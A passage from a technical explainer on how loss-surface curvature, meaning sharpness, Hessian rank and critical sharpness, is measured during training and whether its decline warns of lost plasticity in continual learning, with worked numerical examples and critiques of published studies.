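Features learned on earlier tasks can hide damage in the same way. If they help with the new task, the network may match a fresh one while learning less from each step than it once could. Comparing the two networks shows only the net effect of the helpful features and the damage. Training on random labels removes most of the benefit of earlier features, so it can expose the damage, but only on a task that nobody wants the network to learn.

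Lost trainability can also hide overfitting, since a network that cannot fit its training data cannot memorise them either. If a treatment restores the network's ability to train, the network may start to overfit, and the treatment will seem to have failed because held-out accuracy barely improves.

Stale optimiser averages can damage the weights, because the oversized steps after a task change may leave many units permanently inactive, as they did in Lyle and colleagues' experiment. Clearing the averages at that point no longer helps, so an experimenter who tests too late will attribute to the weights a failure that the optimiser caused. Saving the weights and the optimiser's state at every task boundary avoids this, because the experimenter can return to the last healthy boundary and rerun the next task with only the averages cleared.

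## Measuring curvature while a network trains

Comparing a network with a fresh one can confirm a failure after it has happened. An early warning requires measuring curvature during training, but the full Hessian is too large to compute because it has one entry for every pair of weights. The network that Lewandowski and colleagues train on random-label MNIST has about 335,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 112 billion entries and would take up 450 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights would take up about 200 million terabytes. Researchers therefore estimate only the properties they need, such as the sharpness or the rank, without computing the full matrix.

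### Sharpness by power iteration

Most of these estimates rely on the Hessian-vector product Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in a direction v. Software computes it exactly by taking the gradient of the dot product of the gradient and v, which takes roughly twice as long as computing an ordinary gradient. The result has only one entry per weight.

Power iteration uses these products to find the sharpness:

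1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and make it the new v.
4. Repeat until vᵀHv stops changing. That number is the estimated sharpness.

Each multiplication by the Hessian stretches v most along the most curved direction. In the two-weight bowl, where the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.01, a vector that starts with equal parts of a and b points almost entirely along a after one product. If the eigenvalues were 10 and 9, the part along b would shrink by only 10% per product relative to the part along a, and cutting it to a tenth would take 22 products. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest size, whatever its sign, so if the eigenvalues ran from −12 to 10, it would return −12. A second run on the Hessian with 12 added to every eigenvalue would return 22, and subtracting 12 gives the largest positive eigenvalue, 10.

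Baveja and colleagues update their estimate at every training step with a single Hessian-vector product. One product is enough only if v is already close to the right direction, for example because it carries over from the previous step. They call the extra computation negligible, but a product on the whole mini-batch would take longer than the gradient, so in a large network the added time is small only if they use fewer examples or measure less often.

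With Adam, stability depends on the Hessian H after Adam's rescaling. If P is the diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides each weight's step, the rescaled Hessian is P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. If typical gradients in the bowl are 10 for a and 0.01 for b, the rescaled eigenvalues are 10/10 and 0.01/0.01, so both are 1. Raw and preconditioned sharpness can differ by orders of magnitude in the same network, so a reported value means little unless the researchers say which one it is.

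### Sharpness in a healthy run

On a bowl-shaped loss surface, too large a learning rate makes training diverge. A real loss surface has different curvature in different places, and training usually settles into a pattern that Cohen and colleagues described in 2021 and called the edge of stability. With a constant learning rate, sharpness often falls at first, then climbs (progressive sharpening) to about 2 divided by the learning rate and oscillates around that value. When sharpness passes that value, the weights start to bounce back and forth along the steepest direction, which carries them to a flatter part of the surface.

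Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, tested the limit on image classifiers, translation models and language models trained on mini-batches. Training succeeded only when the network entered a region where sharpness was at or below 2 divided by the learning rate, or fluctuated just above it. Runs that diverged were outside that region shortly beforehand. One image network without normalisation layers diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When the researchers raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps, sharpness fell as the rate rose, and the same network trained successfully.

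A single early reading of sharpness predicted the outcome poorly. Some networks started above the limit and recovered, while others started below it and diverged because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. In one run this took fewer than 100 steps.

These results affect how to read sharpness in a long run. A value of 150 is far above the limit of 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, but below the limit of 200 at 0.01. When a schedule lowers the learning rate, the limit rises and sharpness usually follows, which is normal. For Adam with weight decay, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is

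(2 / learning rate − weight decay) × (1 + β₁) / (1 − β₁)

where β₁ is the share of the old average gradient that Adam keeps at each step. With the common values of 0.001 for the learning rate and 0.9 for β₁, the limit is about 38,000, so a reading in the tens of thousands may be perfectly healthy.

High or rising sharpness does not by itself mean that a network is losing trainability. Baveja and colleagues compared two networks that differed in one setting of their activation function. Sharpness rose in both, but only one lost trainability. They propose using the variability of sharpness, instead of its level, as a warning sign.

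### Critical sharpness

Hessian-vector products are hard to use in large language models. Fast implementations of attention often do not support second derivatives. Power iteration and similar methods may also need hundreds of products and still fail to converge. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used networks of about 10 million weights or fewer.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure curvature without second derivatives. They take the update direction the optimiser has already computed and find the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction would raise the loss. They call this the critical learning rate and define the critical sharpness as 2 divided by it.

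The search starts from a guess. If a step of that size lowers the loss, the search doubles the learning rate until the loss rises, and if not, it halves the rate until the loss falls. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, until the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth. Each test takes one forward pass, which computes the loss without the gradient. In the bowl at a = 1, b = 20, where the loss is 7.00, a search from 0.15 runs as follows:

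| Learning rate tried | Loss after the step | Interval still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.24 | above 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 21.99 | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| 0.225 | 9.80 | 0.15 to 0.225 |
| 0.1875 | 5.82 | 0.1875 to 0.225 |
| 0.2063 | 7.64 | 0.1875 to 0.2063 |
| 0.1969 | 6.68 | 0.1969 to 0.2063 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.2016, which gives a critical sharpness of 9.9, close to the true sharpness of 10. The search took six forward passes, consistent with the five or six Kalra and colleagues report. Six forward passes take about as much compute as two gradients or one Hessian-vector product.

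Critical sharpness measures curvature along the step that the optimiser is about to take, so it depends on the network's current parameters. For plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared size of the gradient along its eigenvector. It therefore never exceeds the ordinary sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, and the gap between the two reflects how far the gradient points away from the direction of highest curvature. For example, if the curvature is 10 along a and 0.01 along b, and descent starts at a = 0, b = 20, the update points along b, so the critical sharpness is 0.01 while the ordinary sharpness is 10.

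Kalra and colleagues first compared ordinary and critical sharpness in small image classifiers. With mini-batches of 500 images, both rose gradually from the start. When each step used all 50,000 images, ordinary sharpness again rose steadily, but critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the limit, so it would give less notice of an approaching instability in that setting. In a language model of about 100 million weights trained with Adam and weight decay, critical sharpness followed the preconditioned sharpness throughout, at a somewhat lower level.

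They then measured OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies from throughout its training. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training (4 trillion tokens) and a later stage on a more selective mixture of text (50 billion tokens). This rise is expected at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time. The readings are approximate because the researchers used batches 60 times smaller than those in the original training and had to rebuild the optimiser's averages, which were not available. They rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the readings from the next 100 steps. The test shows that the method works at this scale, but not whether critical sharpness would warn of a loss of trainability, because the model was not known to be losing it.

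The relative version measures curvature on one dataset while the network trains on another. It takes the update direction from the loss on the training data and searches for the learning rate at which that step would raise the loss on the other dataset. Kalra and colleagues applied it to OLMo-2 7B with mixtures of mathematics and general web text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative sharpness for web text was about ten times that for the other test sets, so even small steps would damage the model's general ability. The curves for the datasets crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allows the largest learning rate that harms none of them. In actual training runs of a billion tokens, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

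This measurement concerns forgetting more than trainability, because it measures how much current training disturbs something the network already does. If the update would raise the other loss at every step size, however small, the critical learning rate is zero and the sharpness is infinite. In practice, the search stops after 40 halvings and returns a very large sharpness instead.

### Approximate rank from per-example gradients

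Sharpness depends on one eigenvalue, but rank depends on many. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate rank from first derivatives alone:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each of m examples.
2. Take the inner product of every pair of these gradients, which gives an m × m matrix.
3. Find its eigenvalues and count how many it takes to cover 99% of their sum.

The approximation to the Hessian is the sum, over the examples, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. This matrix is as large as the Hessian, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the small matrix of inner products between gradients, so with 256 examples, step 3 uses a 256 × 256 matrix instead of one with 335,000 rows. Most of the memory goes to storing the gradients, which take about 340 megabytes for this network and would take about 7 terabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

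Each example adds one direction to the sum, so the estimated rank cannot exceed the number of examples. With 256 examples, the estimate could stay near its maximum of 256 while the true rank fell from 5,000 to 1,000. Lewandowski and colleagues divide the rank by its largest possible value and use only its relative decline. A value of 1 on this scale means there are as many directions as examples, not that every weight contributes curvature.

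The sum only approximates the Hessian because it contains no second derivatives. Take a two-class problem in which the network gives class A a probability p. The curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), but the gradient method uses the squared error of the prediction instead. For p = 0.99, the curvature is 0.0099, while the squared error is 0.0001 if the right answer is A and 0.98 if it is B. If the network is right on 99% of such predictions, the squared errors average to 0.0099, which matches the curvature. At a random-label boundary, the network is often confident and wrong, and the method gives a wrong prediction at p = 0.99 about 99 times too much weight. This affects a relative rank less when all the examples are about equally wrong, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same factor doesn't change the rank.

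Lewandowski and colleagues defend the method by arguing that no example has a gradient in a direction with no curvature. That is not true in general, because a loss that falls in a straight line has a gradient but no curvature. Their direct test is better evidence. They shrank the images to 36 numbers and trained a network of about 3,600 weights, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The estimated relative rank was accurate over the first few tasks, when the network was losing plasticity. It later became less accurate but still followed the overall trend. The method is therefore suitable for detecting a decline, but less suitable for measuring how far the rank has fallen in a badly damaged network.

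### The bulk of the spectrum

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix keeps more of the true curvature than per-example gradients do, because it uses the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For two classes, this is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. A smaller matrix, with one row for each pair of example and output, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For 2,000 images and ten classes, it is 20,000 × 20,000 and fits in 1.6 gigabytes. Under the usual classification loss, the labels do not affect the Gauss-Newton matrix, so its rank could serve as a label-independent indicator, unlike ranks from per-example gradients.

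Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) reduces the computation further. It ignores curvature that involves weights in two different layers. Within each layer, it replaces one very large matrix with two small ones. The first contains the average products of pairs of the layer's inputs, and the second contains the average products of pairs of gradients at its outputs. Each eigenvalue of the layer's approximate curvature is the product of one eigenvalue from each matrix. If the first matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 1 and the second has 2 and 0.1, the layer's eigenvalues are 10, 2, 0.5 and 0.1. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, KFAC reduces the number of matrix entries from 4.3 billion to about 131,000.

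KFAC is exact within a layer only if the size of an input is unrelated to the size of the gradient at the output. Suppose a layer has one weight and there are two examples. In one, the squared input is 4 and the squared output gradient is 0, and in the other the values are swapped. The true curvature is the average of 4 × 0 and 0 × 4, which is 0, but KFAC multiplies the two averages and gets 2 × 2 = 4. Prakash and colleagues use KFAC to design a training penalty that keeps the rank high. They warn that attention layers may need a more specialised approximation.

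Prakash and colleagues measure the spectrum with the Lanczos method, which starts like power iteration but keeps every vector it produces and makes each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones. After 100 Hessian-vector products, it has a 100 × 100 matrix whose eigenvalues approximate some of the Hessian's. The largest and smallest eigenvalues become accurate first, because repeated multiplication favours them. Gilmer and colleagues used the method to find the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue. But 100 products cannot locate all 335,000 eigenvalues, and Lewandowski and colleagues rejected the method for measuring rank because it does not resolve the middle of the spectrum.

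Prakash and colleagues estimate what share of the eigenvalues lies in each range. They run the Lanczos method from random starting vectors, replace each estimated eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve of the right weight, and average the results. This shows clearly whether the spectrum is broad or has shrunk to a spike at zero. A count of eigenvalues above a small threshold is less reliable because it depends on the width of the bell curves. If the width (one standard deviation) equals the threshold, 16% of the weight of an eigenvalue at exactly zero is counted as above the threshold. In a network where most eigenvalues are near zero, that error could be larger than the real count.

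### Four definitions of rank

Even with the exact eigenvalues, the rank depends on its definition. Lewandowski and colleagues count the directions that cover 99% of the sum, while Wang and colleagues use 99% of the sum of squares. Prakash and colleagues count the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold, which is 0.03 in their Continual ImageNet results. Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025), in *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, use the entropy of the spectrum. They divide each eigenvalue by the total to get a share pᵢ and compute

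rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this gives exactly k. Otherwise it gives a number that need not be whole.

The table shows all four applied to a short spectrum and to two longer ones. Each longer spectrum has one large eigenvalue and many small ones, which is closer to a real network's spectrum.

| Definition | 70, 20, 9.5, 0.5 | 50, then 500 of 0.1 | 100, then 500 of 0.1 |
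|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the sum | 3 | 492 | 487 |
| 99% of the sum of squares | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 2.3 | 45 | 15 |
| Count above 0.03 | 4 | 501 | 501 |

On the short spectrum, the definitions give similar values. On the second, their values range from 1 to 501. The third spectrum is the second with its largest eigenvalue doubled. No direction has become flatter, yet the entropy rank drops from 45 to 15. Sharpness normally rises during healthy training, so a falling entropy rank may reflect progressive sharpening rather than a loss of usable directions.

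The fixed threshold has a different weakness, because its count depends on the scale of the eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue of the first spectrum became 1,000 times smaller, the other three definitions would give the same rank, but the count above 0.03 would fall from 4 to 1. That drop is reasonable if the learning rate stays the same, because learning would be slower. Prakash and colleagues derive a threshold from learning speed for a simplified network trained by plain gradient descent. A direction counts if K steps at learning rate η reduce the error along it to a fraction γ or less of its initial value, which requires an eigenvalue of at least about −ln γ / (ηK). In the bowl, with a learning rate of 0.15 and the error halved (γ = 0.5), the threshold is 0.046 for 100 steps and 0.0046 for 1,000. The flat direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01, so it counts only with 1,000 steps. This definition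 comes closest to measuring how many directions the network can learn along in the time it has.

Lewandowski and colleagues use "effective rank" for the 99% count, while Bekal and colleagues use it for the entropy formula, so the name alone does not identify the definition. The rank also depends on which matrix is used. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* computes a threshold rank from the matrix of gradient inner products, whose singular values (the same as its eigenvalues here) are the squares of the gradient matrix's singular values. If the inner-product matrix has singular values 70, 20, 9.5 and 0.5, its 99% rank is 3. The gradient matrix then has singular values of about 8.4, 4.5, 3.1 and 0.7, and its 99% rank is 4.

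### Choosing the data, the layer and the moment

The batch affects both sharpness and rank. Suppose that along the same two directions, one mini-batch has eigenvalues of 10 and 0, and another has 0 and 10. Each has a sharpness of 10 and a rank of 1, but the combined batch has a sharpness of 5 and a rank of 2. Small batches therefore tend to overstate sharpness and understate rank. They also make readings jump from step to step when the weights have barely moved, which matters for any indicator based on the variability of sharpness. Repeated readings within a task should use the same number of examples, and preferably the same examples. Prakash and colleagues use 2,000 examples per reading.

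Measuring one layer takes less computation, but the result may not represent the network. Suppose two weights in different layers each have a curvature of 1, and the Hessian entry that links them is 3. The eigenvalues are then 4 and −2, so the sharpness of the pair is four times that of either weight alone. Layerwise measurements can show where a problem is, as in the per-layer tracking of Baveja and colleagues, but they do not give the sharpness of the whole network.

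Bekal and colleagues measure only the final layer, because the full Hessian was infeasible. A final layer with 200 inputs and ten outputs has 2,010 weights, so its exact Hessian has only about 4 million entries. This Hessian has no negative eigenvalues because the network's outputs depend linearly on these weights, so the entropy formula always works. For the same reason, it does not depend on the labels and would not change at a random-label boundary. In regression with squared error, it depends only on the features that feed the final layer, so its rank reflects the rank of those features. Lewandowski and colleagues found that feature rank did not consistently track loss of plasticity, so a final-layer result is weaker evidence about curvature than the name "Hessian" suggests.

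When to measure curvature depends on the question. Measuring at the start of a task, as Lewandowski and colleagues do for rank, helps test whether the network can learn that task. Prakash and colleagues measure the spectrum at the end of each task as well. Sharpness oscillates at the edge of stability, so a single reading may fall on a peak or in a trough, and many are needed.

Readings may not be comparable across tasks even when taken at the same point in each. In Incremental CIFAR, half of the classes are new at the start of the second task, but only 5 of the 100 are new at the start of the twentieth. A reading at the start of a late task therefore mostly reflects data the network has already learned, for which the rank is low. Prakash and colleagues saw a clear relationship between rank and accuracy over the first ten tasks but a much less clear one over all twenty, and concluded that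 the threshold rank is not an accurate measure of spectral collapse on this problem.

How often to measure curvature depends mainly on how much computation it takes. In a task of 40,000 updates, a Lanczos run of 100 matrix-vector products at the start takes about as much computation as 200 gradients, or 0.5% of the task's total if it uses a normal mini-batch. With 2,000 examples instead of 256, this rises to about 4%. Measuring critical sharpness at every step would roughly triple the computation needed for training, but measuring it at every hundredth step would add only about 2%. It is therefore practical to measure rank at task boundaries and sharpness at regular intervals in small networks. Only critical sharpness has been practical to measure in large language models with billions of weights.

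### The same function with different curvature

Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. A ReLU unit, the most common type of hidden unit in these experiments, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the network computes the same function. But the Hessian changes, because it contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

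In a network with one ReLU unit, a positive incoming weight u and a positive outgoing weight w, the loss for an input of 1 and a target of 1 is ½(uw − 1)². Wherever uw = 1, the loss is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are u² + w² and 0. The sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is 2 when u = w = 1. With u = 10 and w = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the sharpness is about 100, so the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent drops from 1 to 0.02. Adam's rescaling reduces this effect without removing it. Typical gradients in this network are proportional to w for the incoming weight and u for the outgoing one, so the preconditioned sharpness is proportional to u + w and grows about fivefold instead of fiftyfold.

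Rank can change in the same way. Suppose a network has two such units, each responsible for its own example, and all the weights are 1. The non-zero eigenvalues are equal, and the 99% rank is 2. If one unit's weights become 20 and 0.05, its eigenvalue is 200 times the other's and makes up 99.5% of the total, so the rank falls to 1. The network computes the same function as before, and the other unit can learn just as fast at the same learning rate.

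Weights often grow over a long run and may grow unequally on the two sides of a unit, so part of a curvature trend may come from this kind of rescaling. To check, an experimenter can also measure a copy of the network in which each ReLU unit is rescaled so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. The original network's curvature still determines the step-size limits, because that network is the one being trained. If its curvature rank falls over many tasks but the rank of the balanced copies does not, the fall comes from the relative sizes of the weights, and the function the network computes has not become harder to train from.

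## Fewer curvature directions as a warning sign

Researchers turned to Hessian rank because simpler measurements had failed to explain loss of plasticity. When Lewandowski and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2023, four explanations were in circulation:

- weight updates shrink until the weights barely move;
- units go dormant and output almost nothing;
- the features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer, become so alike that they carry fewer independent signals (a fall in feature rank);
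- the weights grow too large.

Each of these is easy to monitor during training, so each was also a candidate warning sign.

### Four explanations that failed

Lewandowski and colleagues tested them on 1,280 MNIST images, shuffling the labels at every task boundary. Each task lasted 200 epochs, and they repeated the experiment 30 times. They varied only the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. Leaky ReLU is like ReLU but passes on a small fraction of each negative input. Tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. The identity function returns its input unchanged, which makes the whole network linear.

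All the non-linear networks reached a low error on the first few tasks. The error of the ReLU and leaky ReLU networks then rose until it was higher than the linear network's, while the tanh and linear networks kept learning. Each of the four explanations failed for at least one activation function.

| Explanation | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Updates shrink | The leaky ReLU network failed while its updates grew |
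| Units go dormant | The leaky ReLU network failed without the predicted rise in dormancy |
| Feature rank falls | The tanh network's feature rank dropped, but it kept learning |
| Weights grow | The ReLU network's weights stopped growing, but it still failed |

As warning signs, the update, dormancy and weight measurements would each have missed a failure, and feature rank would have raised a false alarm. Lewandowski and colleagues also tested feature rank by training a leaky ReLU network with a penalty that keeps the features varied. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, feature rank rose, but so did error.

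Only non-linear networks had failed, so the curvature that non-linear units introduce was the suspected cause. This inference is loose, because a linear network with several layers also has a curved loss surface. A longer run gave better evidence, because the tanh network eventually failed too, and its Hessian rank fell while its feature rank stayed constant.

### Rank on larger problems

Lewandowski and colleagues then measured Hessian rank on Permuted MNIST, the full random-label MNIST, Continual ImageNet and a random-label version of CIFAR-10 with 38,400 images. They took each measurement at the start of a task, using the new task's data. On all four problems, the rank fell in networks whose end-of-task error rose and stayed fairly constant in networks that kept learning. Leaky ReLU networks lasted longer than ReLU networks but never recovered the curvature directions they lost.

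Making the networks wider or deeper also slightly lowered the error at which they levelled off and delayed the loss of trainability, but did not prevent it. An 18-layer ResNet improved over its first few random-label tasks and then got worse, and its Hessian rank fell as well.

The rank results also help explain why the leaky ReLU network's updates grew while it was failing. Its gradient at the start of each task was shrinking and overlapped less with the most curved directions than the ReLU network's gradient did. Lewandowski and colleagues concluded that the leaky ReLU network was spreading its updates over more directions. A large update therefore does not mean that a network is learning well.

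"Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity" presents the loss of curvature directions as the explanation, but its evidence is pairs of curves that show only that the two occur together. It gives no threshold for an alarm and no estimate of how far ahead of an accuracy drop the rank changes. It also says that it is unclear why networks lose curvature directions.

### How error shrinks along each direction

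Prakash and colleagues (ICML 2026) give a theory of why losing curvature directions should prevent learning. They start with the error vector, which lists the prediction minus the target for each network output on each training example. They assume that the outputs change linearly with the weights during a task, that the loss is half the squared length of the error vector, and that every gradient descent step uses all the data.

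Under these assumptions, each step multiplies the error vector by I − ηG. Here I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and G is a matrix that describes how a step correcting one output changes the others. G has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the fraction of the error that remains after K steps is

(1 − ηλ)^K

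Each part of the error therefore shrinks at its own rate, as the two weights did in the bowl. Prakash and colleagues' learning-speed threshold comes from these rates. They call a direction fast if its eigenvalue is at least about −ln γ / (ηK), the size at which its error shrinks to a fraction γ by the end of the task, and slow otherwise. Their rank is the number of fast directions, which is small after spectral collapse.

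With a learning rate of 0.01, a task of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.1, a fast direction must lose at least 90% of its error, so its eigenvalue must be at least 2.3 / 10, or about 0.23. After the task, less than 0.01% of the error remains in a direction with eigenvalue 1, and about 82% remains in one with eigenvalue 0.02.

The same spectrum can look healthy or collapsed depending on the number of steps. For example, a network might have 100 directions, ten with an eigenvalue of 1 and ninety with an eigenvalue of 0.02, with the squared error spread evenly over them.

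| Steps in the task | Threshold | Fast directions | Error left along each 0.02 direction | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 10 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.012 | 100 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

The network keeps most of its loss after 1,000 steps and learns the task almost perfectly after 20,000. At 10,000 steps, it has removed more than 98% of the loss, but the count is still only ten because 0.02 is just below the threshold. A count with a sharp cut-off can therefore make a slightly slow network look as if it has a severe problem.

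A higher learning rate lowers the threshold just as more steps do, but the theory requires the learning rate to be no more than 1 divided by the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue). At that limit, with 1,000 steps and γ = 0.1, a direction is fast only if its eigenvalue is at least 0.23% of the largest one. A network can therefore lose fast directions because its sharpness rises and forces a lower learning rate, even if no other eigenvalue changes.

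### A necessary condition for learning a task

Prakash and colleagues use the slow directions to set a lower limit on the final loss. At least a fraction γ of the error along the slow directions must remain at the end of the task. To reach a target loss, the network therefore needs

slow share of the initial squared error ≤ (target loss / initial loss) / γ²

Suppose the target is 1% of the initial loss. With γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.04, so at least 96% of the squared error must lie along fast directions. The network in the table has 90% of its squared error along slow directions, so it cannot reach the target in 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition rules out no networks. Because the condition is only necessary, a network that meets it can still miss the target.

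The number of fast directions matters only indirectly, because the condition depends on where the error lies. A network with ten fast directions can learn a task easily if nearly all its error lies along them, while one with ninety can fail if its error lies along the remaining ten. Random labels probably spread the error across many directions, which would make the number of fast ones a reasonable guide to whether the network can learn. The number should be a worse guide when a new task resembles earlier ones, because the error may then lie mostly along directions the network can still use.

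The theory is also less secure for classification. Prakash and colleagues extended it by weighting G by the curvature of the loss at each prediction, and tested this on a simplified ReLU network with a fixed pattern of active and inactive units. Training accuracy rose and fell with the rank of the weighted matrix, while the rank of the unweighted matrix stayed fairly flat. The changes in the weighted matrix's rank must have come from the predictions, since nothing else in that matrix could change in the same way.

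Confident predictions make the loss less curved without necessarily slowing learning. If a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the curvature of the loss with respect to its output is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but the slope is 0.99 instead of 0.5. The loss is steep and nearly straight, so the network can initially reduce it faster. The formula for shrinking error applies near a point where the slope is zero, and a network that has just been given contradictory labels is far from one. A drop in rank caused by overconfidence is therefore weaker evidence of lost trainability than a drop caused by damage inside the network.

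### The evidence for spectral collapse

Prakash and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods for preserving plasticity. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on 800 Permuted MNIST tasks, fixing the learning rate at 0.01 to make the loss of plasticity easy to see. The networks that lost plasticity ended up with most of their eigenvalues near zero, while those that kept it had a broad spectrum. Even the networks trained with weight decay, whose accuracy fell by only about 1%, had a slightly narrower spectrum.

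In a Continual ImageNet experiment with 2,000 tasks, an ordinarily trained network had a broad eigenvalue spectrum at task 100 and a collapsed one at task 1,400. An earlier version of the paper reports that accuracy reached about 80% only when at least half of the eigenvalues were larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

It is hard to say how strong the relationship is. Prakash and colleagues plot accuracy against rank and draw a straight line through the points for both problems, but they give no correlation coefficient. The points are averages over five runs, which hides the variation between runs that an alarm would have to handle. Accuracy and rank both decline over a long sequence of tasks, which alone would make them correlate. On Incremental CIFAR, where tasks get harder, the relationship was much less clear.

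The rank in these plots also differs from the rank in the theory. On Continual ImageNet, the best learning rate for ordinary training was 0.0001, with momentum that makes steps about ten times larger. If each task had 1,200 images, as in the original benchmark, 20 epochs in mini-batches of 100 would give 240 steps. For γ = 0.1, the formula then gives an eigenvalue threshold of about 10. The published plots use a cut-off of 0.03, or 0.1 in the earlier version. By the formula, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 would keep about 98% of its error over a whole task. The plots therefore support a link between a shrinking spectrum and falling accuracy, but they don't test whether the number of fast directions determines what the network can learn.

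Prakash and colleagues describe their claim that collapse causes loss of plasticity as empirical. Its best support comes from interventions. When they added a penalty designed to keep the spectrum broad, the network kept its plasticity, and when they removed the penalty, the spectrum narrowed and plasticity declined. But the penalty also changes the features and the size of the weights, so the broader spectrum may not be why it preserves plasticity.

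### What "preceded by" means

Prakash and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICML paper that the failure "is preceded by Hessian spectral collapse at new-task initialization". They measure rank at the start of a task and accuracy at its end, which guarantees this order. The lead time for that task is at most its length, which is 60,000 single-example updates on Permuted MNIST and about 240 mini-batch updates on Continual ImageNet.

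The measurement also needs the new task's data, so it cannot give an early warning before that task arrives. It would be more useful if a low rank at the start of task 100, when the network still learns well, predicted a failure at task 150. Tasks 100 and 1,400 are too far apart for their spectra to show whether it does.

Even a one-task warning may take too much computation to be useful. On Continual ImageNet, a Lanczos run of 100 Hessian-vector products over 1,200 images would need as much computation as 240,000 single-image gradients, while training on the task takes 24,000. It would be faster to train a copy of the network on the task and see whether it learns. Estimating rank from per-example gradients takes far less computation, and on longer tasks the Lanczos run would be smaller relative to training. But if the warning covers only the current task, briefly training a copy gives the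 same notice and measures the ability to learn directly.

### Why directions disappear

If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every example, small changes to its weights do not affect the network's output, so their entries in the Hessian are zero. Prakash and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, each inactive unit removes at least I + O + 1 curvature directions, where I is the number of inputs and O the number of outputs. A network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and ten outputs has 203,530 weights. If 100 of its hidden units are inactive, its Hessian has rank at most 124,030.

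An inactive unit can recover on new data only if some of the new inputs differ enough from the old ones to activate it. A unit provably stays inactive if its margin below zero is large compared with the shift in the inputs and the size of its weights. In random-label problems, the inputs do not change between tasks, so a first-layer unit that is inactive at the end of one task is still inactive at the start of the next and receives no gradient that could reactivate it.

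Inactive units cannot fully explain the loss of plasticity. Leaky ReLU units always pass some signal, but networks that use them also lose plasticity. In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with weight decay had many inactive units and still kept their plasticity everywhere except on Continual ImageNet.

In the Kronecker-factored approximation, the number of curved directions in a layer is the rank of its inputs (the previous layer's features) times the rank of the gradients at its outputs. If the gradients have rank 10 and the inputs fall from rank 200 to rank 20, the layer goes from 2,000 curved directions to 200. The count can therefore fall even if one of the two ranks stays high. Prakash and colleagues tested a penalty that kept only the features varied, and the network still lost plasticity on all four of their problems, although on Continual ImageNet the penalty worked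 for the first half of training.

**Uneven weight matrices.** A weight matrix stretches signals by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) report in *SingularClip* that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in every layer but the last during training on random-label CIFAR images. Gradients pass backwards through the same matrices, so a singular value of 0.01 makes the corresponding gradient component a hundred times smaller on its way to the earlier layers. The corresponding Gauss-Newton curvature falls ten-thousandfold, because it depends on the square of the singular value.

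To test the effect on learning, Kastner and colleagues initialised networks with a chosen number of singular values equal to 1 and the rest close to zero, then rescaled the matrices to the same overall size. Networks with fewer large singular values needed more steps to fit a subset of MNIST perfectly. This supports a causal effect because the researchers set the unevenness themselves. They also prove that, in a simplified two-layer linear network, the time to learn a task can grow at least with the logarithm of the ratio. They note that limiting only the largest singular value leaves the smallest free to shrink, so monitoring only the largest could miss a loss of directions.

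**Symmetry and weight decay.** Many changes to a network's weights, such as swapping two hidden units, don't affect its output. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023), Liu Ziyin proves that weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours solutions that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For a swap, these are solutions in which the two units are identical. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) explains that this happens because moving any set of weights to the nearest symmetric point reduces their overall size.

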